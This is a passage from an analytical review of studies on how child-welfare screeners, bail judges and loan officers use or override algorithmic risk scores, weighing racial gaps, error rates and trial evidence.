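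The gap between Black and white children in screeners' decisions to investigate narrowed most among calls scoring 18 to 20, where it fell by 6 percentage points from about 9. It should have widened if screeners had only moved part of the way toward the algorithm's decisions, because the tool gave more Black than white children high scores. Instead, screeners began to treat high-scoring families more alike, which Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute largely to the alert that made investigation the default. The overall gap later widened again, but the improvement among high-scoring calls lasted.

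How the gap closed matters to families. The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR, 2019), an advocacy group, responded to an evaluation the county had commissioned by objecting that agencies should treat Black families more like white families, not the other way around.

Rittenhouse and colleagues' figures don't show which of these happened. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the investigation rate fell by 4 points for calls about Black children and hardly changed for calls about white children. When the researchers accounted for the year and month of each call, the rate rose by 2.5 points for white children and fell by less than 1 point for Black children.

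The choice of starting date may explain much of this. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), the county's evaluation found that screeners had been investigating a shrinking share of calls and that the decline stopped when the tool was introduced. An average that goes back to 2010 therefore makes later rates look low. Cheng and colleagues' baseline covers only the 19 months before the AFST, and in their data the share investigated rose from 52.5 to 61.8 percent for Black children and from 41.2 to 52.8 percent for white children. NCCPR has a point, because the gap narrowed only through a larger increase for white families.

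According to Cheng and colleagues, the same evaluation found that the county's decisions to investigate became more accurate, while decisions to close a call may have become slightly less accurate and racial gaps in accuracy may have widened. Child Welfare Monitor adds that part of the improvement later disappeared.

### Removals from home

Rittenhouse and colleagues found a proportionally larger drop in the racial gap in removals. Before the AFST, a call about a Black child was 3.7 percentage points more likely than a call about a white child to be followed by a removal within three months. After the tool was introduced, the gap fell by 1.9 points, about half. Investigators do not see the score, so if the tool caused this change, it did so by changing which families they visited.

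The reduction could have had another cause in 2016, such as the opioid crisis, which mainly affected white communities and could have led to more removals of white children. The researchers accounted for drug allegations and used a comparison group of abuse reports that state law requires the county to investigate regardless of score. This gave a similar reduction of 1.7 points, but the evidence was weaker (p < 0.1).

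They also checked whether decisions had improved by counting false negatives, which were calls that a screener closed but where the county removed a child within six months. These fell from 1.5 to 1.2 percent of calls about white children and from 3.0 to 2.7 percent of calls about Black children. The researchers took the larger proportional fall for white children as a sign that the tool disproportionately added high-risk white families to the investigations, but the two falls were almost equal in percentage points.

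Investigations that did not lead to a removal also became slightly less common overall, but they increased among the highest-scoring families, as one would expect if screeners became more reluctant to close those calls. Whether this increase harmed families depends on what the visits achieved, since an investigator can arrange help without removing a child. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the AFST and still work with the county.

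Evidence from other places also gives little support to the fear that scores widen racial gaps. Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, found that across 121 counties in eight states, the number of investigated children with confirmed maltreatment fell by about 1 percent after agencies adopted risk tools. The decline was concentrated among lower-risk, Black and Hispanic children. It could mean fewer mistaken findings against parents or more missed abuse.

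### Fewer injuries without following the score

*Better Together?* reports a randomized trial in a large Colorado county that measured what happened to children using data from outside the agency's own records. From November 2020 to March 2022, teams of about five workers could see a removal-risk score only for randomly selected households. A team heard the caller's allegation, checked the score if it was available, and then deliberated until everyone agreed. Teams did not have to use the tool, but they recorded a score in their notes at least 73 percent of the time when they could see one.

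The researchers matched 4,681 children to hospital records from across the state. Children whose score was available went on to have 21 percent fewer injury admissions, about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.068), and its margin of error runs from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of 2 percent. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also improved slightly (p = 0.046).

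These figures are from the February 2026 version. An earlier version of *Better Together?* put the fall in injury admissions at 29 percent. The researchers also corrected a statistical error that had made the narrowing of health gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income look highly significant. They still estimate that the tool narrowed these gaps, but the changes could be due to chance.

The teams did not achieve this by following the score. They investigated about 30 percent of children whether or not they could see the score, and seeing it did not make them investigate high-scoring children more often. An earlier draft reported that seeing the score made teams slightly less inclined to investigate high-scoring families. That result came from including 544 children whose cases went to an overflow group that never opened the tool, and it disappeared when the researchers excluded those children.

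Teams that could see the score seemed to make better choices about which families to investigate. When a team closes a report, the agency does not investigate, so the child's later hospital visits help show whether closing it was safe. When teams had the score, children whose reports they closed had somewhat fewer harmful outcomes, although this evidence is also weak (p < 0.1). Among children sent for investigation, investigators found injuries on 11 percent when the team had the score and 6 percent when it did not.

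The researchers think the score summarized a long case history at a glance, leaving the team more time to discuss the current allegation. When teams had the score, their notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to contain words about timing, such as "new" or "prior." The benefits came mainly in difficult cases, including those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

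This explanation is plausible, but the notes are weak evidence for it. A worker might write "prior history" just to explain a high score. The researchers also trained a model to predict from a note's topics whether the team had access to the score. Given one note written with access and one written without, the model would correctly identify which was which about 55 percent of the time, only slightly better than chance.

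The fall in injuries is also large for such a modest change in decisions. Suppose that, for every 100 children, the score led teams to investigate 5 they would otherwise have passed over and to close reports on 5 others. To prevent 3.4 admissions per 100 children, each swap would have to prevent about 0.7 admissions, four times the average number per child. That could happen if the teams found the children in the greatest danger. The share of children with extremely high values on the hospital index did fall, from 1.5 to 0.6 percent. But so few children had such values that chance could account for much of the difference, and another trial would be more informative than further analysis of this one.

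The law ruled out directly testing whether the county would have done even better by following the score automatically, so the researchers simulated a rule that investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Where the rule agreed with a team that had not seen the score, they used the child's actual outcome. Where the team had investigated and the rule would not, they assumed the child would have been just as well off without a visit, which favors the rule. For children whom only the rule would have investigated, they tried a range of possible benefits from an investigation. Even with the favorable assumption, the rule did not clearly outperform teams that could see the score.

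The most direct evidence on the teams' disagreements with the tool comes from children who scored 20 but whose reports the teams closed. These children later had far more hospital visits for harm than average when teams couldn't see the score, but only slightly more when they could. With the score visible, teams still closed some of the highest-scoring reports, but they seem to have become better at choosing which ones (p = 0.07).

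Teams in the trial saw the score before they deliberated, whereas Douglas County's teams saw a similar score only after they had reached a view, and mostly treated it as a check on their work. An agency that holds the score back to prevent anchoring might lose the score's value as a prompt. A trial that varied when teams saw the score could test this.

In another recent trial, staff did act on high scores. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors had a score as well as the usual files, more of the children with the highest predicted risk went into foster care or received services, while little changed for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment also fell, and the researchers found no sign that racial gaps had widened. The fall in reports is encouraging, but some of it may have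 occurred because people are less likely to report a home after the child has left it.

### Removal is not the same as harm

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) says the AFST estimates the probability of "safety issues so significant" that a judge will order a child's removal within two years. Removal is a decision that caseworkers and judges make, usually after someone has reported the family and an investigator has visited, but this wording treats it as a measure of danger. Critics cited by Cheng and colleagues object that tools like the AFST learn from biased data and do not predict true abuse or neglect.

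Removal can be a misleading test of whether a screener was right to override a score. Suppose a screener decides that a child is safe despite a risk score of 20 and closes the call. Four months later, the family loses its apartment, someone else reports it, and the county removes the child. A researcher who uses removal as the test would count the screener's decision as a false negative. But if the child was never in danger from the parents, the screener was right and the removal may have been the mistake. If nobody had reported the family again, the researcher would count the decision as correct, even if a parent was hurting the child.

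Rittenhouse and colleagues' error rates depend on removal decisions, which the researchers accept can be biased. The false negative rate is about twice as high for Black children as for white children. Screeners may be missing serious cases more often among Black families, or other people may be more likely to report those families again. The researchers argue that the AFST is unlikely to have changed how often removal decisions are wrong. That is a fair defense of comparing the same group before and after 2016, but it does little to justify comparing Black and white families.

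They also estimated that screeners investigated Black children more often than white children with the same chance of later removal, by roughly 9 to 10 percentage points before the AFST and 6 to 7 afterwards. If the county removes Black children at a lower level of danger than white children, a Black child with the same chance of removal as a white child is in less danger, and the real unwarranted gap is larger than these figures.

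Agencies have practical reasons to predict removal. It is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in their records, and the score does help predict harm. In the Colorado trial, children with higher scores later had more hospital visits associated with maltreatment, which is independent evidence because child-protection staff do not decide who gets injured. But the score can still be too high for families whom agencies have watched closely.

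A screener needs more than a prediction of harm, even a perfect one, to decide whether to investigate. In Colorado, the agency had already investigated 30 percent of the highest-scoring children within the previous year, and another visit might have achieved little. Closing a new call about one of these children could be the right decision even if the child remained at high risk.

Cheng and colleagues found that the AFST predicted the outcomes it was trained to predict better than the workers did. This is a fair test of the algorithm, but it says little about how well the workers did their job, because they weren't trying to predict those outcomes. Hospital records provide a more independent test, although they miss neglect that never sends a child to a hospital.

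## Whether overrides are more accurate than the algorithm

Bail courts offer a better test of human judgment than child-protection hotlines because they record whether released defendants return to court and whether the police arrest them again. Studies of two courts seem to disagree, but their results can both be right because the algorithms differed in how many people they would release compared with the judges. In a large mid-Atlantic city, about 90 percent of judges did worse than a simple algorithm when they overrode it, and that algorithm released as many people as they did. In Dane County, Wisconsin, following the PSA automatically would have released fewer people than the judge did and led to more needless cash bail.

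### A city where most judges did worse than the algorithm

The city that Angelova and colleagues studied had its own risk tool, a points table tested on local defendants. Judges received a printed report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The report also gave a recommendation and all the facts behind the scores. The tool recommended detention only for defendants with a new-arrest score of 6, about 16 percent of cases. For everyone else it recommended release, usually with regular check-ins by phone or in person.

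Judges overrode 18 percent of the recommendations. They detained 12 percent of the people the tool recommended releasing and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining. The report still influenced their decisions. Where the recommendation switched from release to detention, the share of defendants released fell by nearly 14 percentage points. People just on either side of that line were about equally risky, so most of the drop probably came from what the judge saw in the report, which could be the recommendation itself or the change in the displayed score from 5 to 6.

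On average, the overrides made decisions less accurate. The misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than if each judge had released the same number of people in order of their scores. About 90 percent of the 62 judges did worse than the algorithm by this measure, and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent did worse than if they had chosen at random. These figures come from the 2023 working paper. In the 2025 version, published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Angelova and colleagues still report the 90 and 10 percent figures and conclude that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

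Judges differed widely in how well they chose whom to release. At the same release rate, people released by a judge near the bottom of the ranking had a misconduct rate 6.6 percentage points higher than people released by a judge near the top. The people released by stricter judges committed no less misconduct than those released by lenient ones. They should have committed less if the stricter judges had been detaining the riskiest people first.

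Luck does not explain all of this variation. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, a judge who seemed one point worse than the algorithm in the earlier half was, on average, 0.69 points worse in the later half.

Kleinberg and colleagues had already found in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) that an algorithm could substantially outperform bail judges working alone. Their algorithm used machine learning to build many small decision trees and combine their predictions. Angelova and colleagues built the same kind of algorithm from the facts in their city's points table. It did better than 95 percent of judges but lowered misconduct by only another 0.4 points, so the simple table had already captured most of what those facts could predict.

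### Worse than the algorithm, or worse than chance

The people judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9 percent. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7 percent if judges had chosen whom to release at random, and 13.8 percent if the court had released exactly the people the algorithm recommended releasing. So roughly half of the gap between the judges and the algorithm comes from judges doing worse than chance, and the rest comes from the algorithm doing slightly better than chance.

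The claim that judges did worse than chance is less certain than the claim that they did worse than the algorithm, because it depends on the estimated 14.7 percent rate for all defendants, which has the weaknesses described in an earlier section. If the true rate were 15.7 percent, which is well within the margin of error, the average judge would have done about as well as chance, but still about two points worse than the algorithm's 13.8 percent.

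The comparison with the algorithm is more reliable than the comparison with chance because judges released 88 percent of the people the algorithm recommended releasing, so few outcomes are missing. Even when the researchers tested best and worst cases, at least 87 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. The share who did worse than chance could plausibly be anything from about 40 to 97 percent.

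The researchers also point out that the city could have lowered its misconduct rate by releasing everyone. Doing so would have increased the total amount of misconduct. The city released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those released committed misconduct, which is about 13 of every 100 defendants. If the city had released all of them, the figure would have been nearly 15. Whether the extra misconduct is worth accepting depends on how much detention harms the other people in jail.

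### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues called a judge high-skill if the estimated probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm was below 90 percent. This definition is generous, since a judge with an 80 percent chance of being worse would qualify. Still, the high-skill group had misconduct rates 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's on average, while the low-skill group's were 3.5 points above.

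The groups were alike in experience, gender, race, political party and legal training. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be high-skill, but the researchers tested many characteristics, so this result could easily be a coincidence.

High-skill judges also overrode the algorithm about as often as low-skill judges, at similar scores and for similar defendants. When the recommendation switched to detention, the probability of release fell by almost the same amount in both groups. Being more influenced by the score therefore doesn't explain why some judges did worse.

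The researchers next trained one algorithm per group to imitate its decisions using only the facts in the points table. The two imitations performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the original algorithm. The high-skill judges did better than their imitation, while the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. The gap between the groups must therefore have come from something other than how they used the facts in the table.

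Some of the difference was visible in how judges responded to the rest of the printed report. Low-skill judges were less willing than high-skill judges to release people who had no phone number or lived out of state, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, or people for whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, though both did predict misconduct.

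However, the researchers could trace only about one of the low-skill judges' 3.5 extra points of misconduct to these predictable mistakes in using the report. They found no pattern in the choices behind the rest. Judges in this city generally decided from the report before the hearing, without asking the defendant any questions. The hearing was held by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. The judges had few opportunities to learn anything beyond the report, so much of the remaining 2.5 points was probably noise.

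But that makes the high-skill judges' success harder to explain, because they worked from the same report and the predictable part of their decisions gave them no advantage over the algorithm. They may have read the descriptions of the charges more carefully and noticed details that the researchers' simple coding of the reports missed.

High-skill judges may also have been better at supervising people than at predicting their behavior. For defendants with the same score, they were 9.9 percentage points less likely than low-skill judges to set cash bail. They were 12.8 points more likely to order supervision, 9.3 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions and 7.2 points more likely to forbid contact with a victim. Angelova and colleagues treat these conditions as a way of using private information about what a defendant needs. But if drug treatment prevents misconduct, a judge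 who orders it will see less misconduct among released defendants without being any better at choosing whom to release. A court could then get some of the same benefit by following the algorithm's recommendations and ordering more treatment.

Low-skill judges also seemed more prone to the reaction noted earlier, becoming harsher after an unrelated defendant was arrested for a violent crime. Over the next four shifts, release rates fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points among all judges and 5.6 points among low-skill judges, but showed no change among high-skill judges. A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the low-skill group's release rate reaching its lowest point, about 12 points down, in the second shift after the event. Each group's figure is imprecise, so the difference could be due to chance. The reaction mainly affected nonwhite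 defendants, whose release rate dropped by 10 points, while the rate for white defendants hardly changed.

In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill group gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while the low-skill group gave more to demographic facts, especially race. This pattern fits the court data, but with so few judges it is only weak evidence of which private information is useful.

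### Dane County: more agreement but no more accuracy

In the Dane County trial, the judge's decisions conflicted with the PSA's recommendations in slightly more than 30 percent of the cases where the judge wasn't shown the score. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the PSA raised agreement with its recommendations by 5.6 percentage points, but the error rate didn't change. It would have fallen by the same amount if the judge had changed only wrong decisions, so the judge seems to have given up right decisions about as often as wrong ones.

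The researchers reached a similar conclusion when they analyzed recommendations for cash bail and for release separately, finding no sign that the judge became better at choosing which ones to override. These results come from interim data on 1,891 cases, about 40 percent of the trial, and the researchers counted only new arrests as harm.

Following the PSA automatically would have imposed cash bail on substantially more people who would not have been arrested again. The researchers found no clear difference in how many people were released and then arrested.

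The better approach therefore depends on how bad needless bail is compared with a new arrest. Ben-Michael and colleagues repeated the comparison with ratios from 0.01 to 100. The judge working without the PSA did better than the PSA alone if a needless bail order was at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who was then arrested. Below 1.78, the data did not clearly show which was better.

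Many counties would set the ratio below 1.78. The county in the earlier example would accept three needless bail orders to prevent one new arrest, so its ratio is one third, and it cannot use the trial to decide whether to trust the judge or the PSA. The comparison was also inconclusive at every ratio for white defendants and for women.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked Llama 3, an open-weight language model, to recommend bail or release. Its recommendations too would have led to more needless bail than the judge's decisions. This result is dated, because far more capable models have since replaced Llama 3. The comparison was also uneven, because the model received only the PSA's inputs, while the judge had a police officer's account of the arrest.

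### How both findings can be true

The studies used different benchmarks. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only whether judges chose the right people to release. In Dane County, researchers compared the judge's decisions with the county's recommendations, which also reflect a policy on how many people should face bail. That policy was stricter than the judge's. Working alone, the judge gave about 75 percent of defendants a signature bond, and the figures on disagreement imply that the PSA framework would have recommended one for about 63 percent.

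A judge can do worse than the algorithm on one comparison and better on the other. Suppose a court has 1,000 defendants. If released, the 600 with low scores each have a 15 percent chance of a new arrest, the 150 with middle scores a 30 percent chance, and the 250 with high scores a 40 percent chance. The county recommends release only for the low-score group. The judge releases 750 people, of whom 150 are arrested again.

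| | Judge | County's recommendations | Lowest scores, at the judge's release rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 750 | 600 | 750 |
| Released, then arrested | 150 | 90 | 135 |
| Given needless bail | 165 | 255 | 150 |
| Total errors | 315 | 345 | 285 |
| Arrest rate among those released | 20% | 15% | 18% |

This judge makes fewer errors than the county's recommendations and imposes much less needless bail, as in Dane County. But if the court had released the 750 people with the lowest scores, it would have made fewer errors of both kinds, as in the mid-Atlantic city. The county could do better than both its judge and its current framework by keeping the scores and also recommending release for the middle band.

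Nobody has shown that this would work in the real Dane County. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method can evaluate any computable rule, so researchers could use it to test a more lenient framework on the same data. However, the missing outcomes might leave the answer uncertain.

A second possibility is that the one judge who made all the decisions in the Dane County data was unusually good. That would be consistent with the mid-Atlantic city, where about one in ten judges did better than the algorithm.

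The judge in Dane County also had more information. A defense lawyer sometimes described the defendant's job and family, whereas public defenders in the mid-Atlantic city gave only cursory information, usually after the judge had decided. The city had built its algorithm from local cases, while Dane County used the PSA, a national tool that predicted missed hearings poorly there.

The studies do not conflict on whether showing judges a score improves their decisions, because only the Wisconsin trial included cases without a score for comparison.

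### Utah: what bail costs and what it prevents

Judges in the Utah trial were much harsher than the PSA, so their overrides mostly meant setting bail when it recommended release. The arrest records suggest that these overrides were not random. Imai and colleagues report how many defendants in each group were arrested or cited for a new crime within two years:

| | Judge not shown the PSA | Judge shown the PSA |
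|---|---|---|
| Release recommended, judge released | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| Release recommended, judge set bail | 14.0% | 14.8% |
| Release not recommended, judge released | 17.4% | 15.9% |
| Release not recommended, judge set bail | 23.1% | 23.9% |

Whatever the PSA recommended, the people judges chose to release were less likely to be arrested than the people given bail. So judges could tell higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones to some extent within each recommendation. But they may have relied on facts already in the score, since people with different scores can get the same release recommendation. Bail can also change behavior, by keeping someone in jail or making them lose a job, so the table doesn't show what the second and fourth groups would have done if released.

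Most decisions to set bail against a release recommendation still look unnecessary, because about 86 percent of the people affected were not arrested for a new crime.

For a fuller comparison, Imai and colleagues consider what each defendant would do on bail as well as after release, which the usual way of counting errors ignores. If a new crime after release does one unit of damage, the simplest version of their approach is:

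damage from release = chance of a crime if released

damage from bail = cost of bail + *k* × chance of a crime on bail

Here *k* is the damage done by a crime committed on bail, where a crime committed after release without bail does 1 unit. Suppose a defendant has a 30 percent chance of committing a crime if released and a 28 percent chance on bail. The usual way of counting errors in effect sets *k* to zero, so bail seems worthwhile if the order itself does less than 0.30 units of damage. But a crime harms the victim just as much when the offender is on bail, which makes *k* equal to 1. Bail then prevents only 0.02 units of damage, so it is worthwhile only if a crime is at least 50 times as bad as a bail order.

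The researchers also allowed for regret, an extra penalty when a judge sets bail for someone who would have done no harm if released. They then varied these values and looked for combinations in which the judges clearly did better with the PSA or without it.

The larger the penalty they assigned to cash bail, the wider the range of values for which judges did better with the PSA. A small penalty for regret generally widened the range too, but larger penalties added little. Raising *k* also usually widened it, except for violent crime when they left regret out. For some combinations of values, the data did not favor either side.

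Much of this result reflects leniency. Utah judges released more people when they saw the PSA, so anyone who considers cash bail very harmful will prefer those decisions even if the judges became no better at choosing whom to release. The analysis also assumes that the researchers accounted for everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's later behavior. This assumption is more believable in Utah than in most courts because judges there decided from files, and the researchers obtained them, including the officers' written accounts.

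### Could the judges have had other aims?

Other aims do not seem to explain why most judges predicted less accurately than the algorithm. In the mid-Atlantic city, the law allows bail judges no aim other than prediction. Weighting offenses by their cost to society hardly changed the results, with 91 percent of judges still doing worse than the algorithm. To check whether judges were deliberately favoring some groups, Angelova and colleagues repeated the comparison, grouping defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

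These tests rule out some aims better than others. A judge who wanted to release more young people, for instance, could look bad overall but should still choose well among young people. But one who showed mercy to people caring for a sick parent would look bad in every group, because the data don't record who has a sick parent.

Mercy could also explain only about half of the overrides, those in which judges released people the tool recommended detaining. In the rest, judges detained people it recommended releasing. A judge might detain low-risk people to punish them for the alleged crime, but that is not a lawful aim at this stage, so it would hardly justify the judge's use of discretion.

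Concern for racial fairness doesn't explain the poor results either. About a third of judges had smaller racial gaps than the algorithm in release rates for people with the same potential for misconduct. If low-skill judges had been sacrificing accuracy for fairness, they should have been over-represented in this group. Instead, judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer.

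Self-interest may also influence when judges override the algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for reelection were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the election, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct changed little. This is some evidence against the view that overrides are mostly mistakes, because following more recommendations should then have reduced misconduct. But an election affects only a short period, so a modest improvement would be easy to miss.

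The objection has more force in sentencing and child protection, where judges and screeners properly consider more than risk.

### When to show a score, and when to follow it

A court can show the score in some cases and withhold it in others. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the Dane County data to look for cases where showing the PSA reduced the judge's errors. They considered only simple rules based on the PSA's scores, so that a rule could not switch back and forth between showing and withholding the PSA as a defendant's risk increased.

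The best rule was to show the PSA only if the defendant had fairly high scores for both missing court and a new arrest, and also had the flag for a new violent arrest. In most cases, the judge would not see the PSA. The researchers also asked when the judge should simply follow the PSA, and required strong evidence before replacing the judge's own decision. They found that the judge should do so only in some cases with high scores and the violence flag.

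Showing the PSA selectively would prevent only about one error per 100 cases compared with never showing it. The rule for when to follow it would prevent even fewer, 0.4 per 100 under the researchers' cautious assumptions. These estimates come from interim data on one judge, so they are a weak basis for policy elsewhere.

There is a theoretical case for withholding some recommendations. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model people who treat a recommendation as a reference point and feel a loss more strongly when they depart from it. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 40 percent chance of committing misconduct and considers needless detention as bad as a mistaken release. The judge releases the defendant, because release has a 40 percent chance of being a mistake and detention has a 60 percent chance. If the tool recommends detention and a mistake made against its advice feels twice as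 bad, the expected loss from release doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. That is more than the 0.6 for detention, so the judge detains the defendant even though their estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

This resembles Albright's explanation of Kentucky judges' decisions, in which a recommendation changed how much blame a mistake would bring. McLaughlin and Spiess show that an algorithm can improve such a person's decisions by withholding some recommendations. Withholding them would make sense in close cases where the judge is likely to know something useful. But if the court withholds the score only when risk is low or moderate, as the Dane County rule would, the judge might learn that a missing score means the defendant is not in the highest-risk group.

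The mid-Atlantic results suggest that a court should also consider which judge is deciding. A rule that made overrides harder would probably help most of that city's judges and hinder the best ones. Angelova and colleagues suggest that other judges could learn from the better ones, for instance by ignoring race and checking what a defendant can afford before setting bail. They also suggest giving judges regular feedback about released defendants who later committed misconduct. That could backfire, because judges would see their mistaken releases but not their needless detentions. In Green and Chen's online experiment, participants who learned the outcome after each case made worse predictions.

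The city also could not reserve the power to override for its best judges. Angelova and colleagues can estimate what share of judges did better than the algorithm, but even with more than three years of cases, their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify those judges reliably.

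## Loan officers' discretion over credit scores

Loan officers correct some of a credit score's mistakes but also introduce new ones. In one randomized experiment, suppliers with more freedom to depart from a credit model had fewer late payments, and the gains were concentrated among private firms that disclosed little publicly. In another, car loans made by human underwriters were less profitable and defaulted more often than those made by an automated system.

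### How lending differs from bail

Loan officers can learn from the lender's records of which approved borrowers repaid, and lenders can pay them for results. Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, note that most types of lender base officers' pay partly on how much they lend and how well the loans perform.

But this feedback covers only approved applicants (the selective labels problem). An officer who learned only from visible mistakes would probably become too strict, although a bonus for making more loans would encourage leniency.

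Lenders can also lend less or charge more instead of refusing a loan. Holding the approval rate fixed, as Angelova and colleagues did with release rates for bail judges, is not quite enough for a fair comparison, because two officers could approve the same people while one lends them twice as much.

### Suppliers who could adjust a credit model

Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine plus man*, tested what happens when lenders get more discretion to depart from a score. The 428 lenders were suppliers that let business customers pay after delivery. All subscribed to Credit2B, a company whose neural network predicts whether a customer will pay late and recommends a credit limit.

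On November 30, 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit and told them to use it if they had private information about a customer. Most suppliers used Credit2B's recommendation in the paperwork for approving credit. Moving the slider changed the limit on the credit report, so staff could depart from the model and still have a matching report on file.

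In the October 2019 version of the paper, Costello and colleagues report that departures from the recommended limits increased 18 percent more among suppliers with the slider than among the others. Total credit did not change detectably, so these suppliers mostly moved credit from some customers to others. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and more of their credit went to customers with lower scores.

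Even so, the reduction in late payments over the next two months was 13 percent larger for suppliers with the slider. The experiment did not hold the approval rate fixed, and the researchers could not see refusals directly. But total credit stayed about the same, so the suppliers can't have achieved this simply by lending less.

The improvement came mainly from private firms with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. For public companies, and for private firms with such accounts, suppliers with the slider did no better than those without it. Suppliers with the slider did worse with customers who also bought on credit from many other suppliers. Discretion therefore seems to have corrected some of the model's errors and added others.

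Some of the added risk may have been deliberate, because a supplier can offer generous credit to win orders. Orders rose 68 percent more among suppliers with the slider, but that figure is hard to believe, because these suppliers sell on credit and a jump in orders should have increased total credit too. The order data also relied partly on customers' own projections.

Late payments may also have fallen for a reason other than better prediction. One supplier recorded that a customer had promised to pay because the supplier had offered 45-day terms from the start. This comment is useful private information, but it also suggests that generous credit can make a customer pay more reliably, so some suppliers may have improved their customers' behavior without predicting it better. Credit scores from another company, Experian, give some support to the view that suppliers did predict better, because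 those scores also improved by 2 to 3 points more for the customers of suppliers with the slider.

Actual credit differed from the recommendation by an average of 62 percent across the sample, so suppliers without the slider also used plenty of discretion. The experiment therefore did not compare people with a model working alone. The researchers also had no preregistered plan for dividing customers into groups, which makes the finding about obscure firms less certain than the overall result. One of the researchers serves on Credit2B's advisory board.

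### Human underwriters against an automated system

A large American car lender compared people and an algorithm more directly. It buys loans that dealerships arrange for customers with poor credit, bidding against other lenders for each one. From 2013, it randomly sent about half of its applications to human underwriters and half to an automated system that made the whole decision, including the interest rate. About two million applications produced 140,000 loans.

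In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found that the automated system's loans were 10.2 percent more profitable than human underwriters' loans and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate, both in relative terms. In their 2021 slides, they reported that the humans' loans earned a profit of 26.4 percent of the money invested. The system's profit was 2.7 percentage points higher, and its default rate was 1.6 points lower. The humans also charged about 0.44 points less interest, which should have made their loans slightly easier to repay.

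Many of the loans were still running, so the researchers estimated part of the profit. Among loans old enough to have run their full term, the system's advantage was almost the same, at 2.5 points.

The human underwriters had a reason to charge too little, because they earned a monthly commission and a lower rate made a bid more likely to win. For high-risk borrowers, the lender restricted loans above 125 percent of the car's value, or $12,500 on a $10,000 car. Human underwriters made an unusually large number of loans just below that limit, often to riskier borrowers, which suggests that the commission influenced them. On loans just below the limit, the system's profit advantage grew to 7.5 points.

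These underwriters seem to have added errors to serve their own interests, but some of the gap between them and the automated system may come from their instructions. The lender's guidelines required them to sort borrowers into broad risk tiers, each with its own interest rate. The automated system instead put each borrower's details into a regression equation, according to the online appendix by Jansen and colleagues. An underwriter who must treat everyone in a tier alike will misprice some loans even with perfect judgment.

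Humans and the system performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but the humans did worse than the system on risky and complex ones. The system's profit advantage was 4.1 points in the quarter of loans with the lowest credit scores, compared with 1.9 points in the quarter with the highest. This runs against the idea that people might be expected to do best with unusual applicants, whose circumstances a formula could miss.

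The experiment did not fix the approval rate, and the number of loans depended on winning bids as well as approving applications. In an early version of the study, Jansen and colleagues noted that the humans and the system had produced roughly equal numbers of loans, so neither was obviously much stricter. However, the system charged more, so it could have approved more applicants and lost more auctions.

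Each application went to either an underwriter or the system, so the results also can't show how well underwriters would have corrected the system's decisions. An underwriter who does worse than the system overall could still catch some of its mistakes.

### Scores that made committees work harder

A score can change how people work even before they see it. Paravisini and Schoar studied BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes small loans to businesses without audited accounts. Loan officers visit applicants and estimate their income, for instance by counting the occupied tables in a restaurant at lunchtime. A committee of the officer, the branch manager and one or two specialists then decides on the loan. If the committee can't decide, it refers the case to a regional manager or sends the officer to collect more information, and both take up the bank's time.

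The bank built a score from the information already in its application files. In eight branches over four months, the researchers randomly assigned 1,421 applications to three groups. Committees saw no score for the first group and saw the score at the start for the second. For the third, they made a provisional decision, knowing that they would see the score immediately afterwards, and could then revise their decision.

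Without a score, committees failed to decide on 11 percent of applications. Providing a score reduced that share by 4.6 percentage points. Committees with a score also spent about 16 percent longer per application, and most of the extra time went to the harder ones.

Committees that made a provisional decision before seeing the score reached a final decision 5.2 percentage points more often than committees without a score, and 3.9 points of that increase came before they saw it. About three quarters of the effect therefore can't have come from the score's information. Committees almost never revised their provisional decisions after seeing the score, so there was little sign that they anchored on it.

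The researchers aren't sure why the prospect of a score made people more decisive. Committee members may have worried about looking careless once a score was available for comparison. They may also have felt safer making decisions that a score could help justify if the borrower defaulted. Albright similarly proposed that protection from blame influenced Kentucky judges.

By the third month, committees were deciding as often on applications without a score as on those with one. The researchers think members had learned to work out the score from the file. To avoid this problem, the researchers also compared the eight trial branches with similar branches outside the trial. Lending volume was unchanged. Defaults were 1.2 percentage points lower in the trial branches, though the evidence for this is weak (p < 0.1). Average returns also rose.

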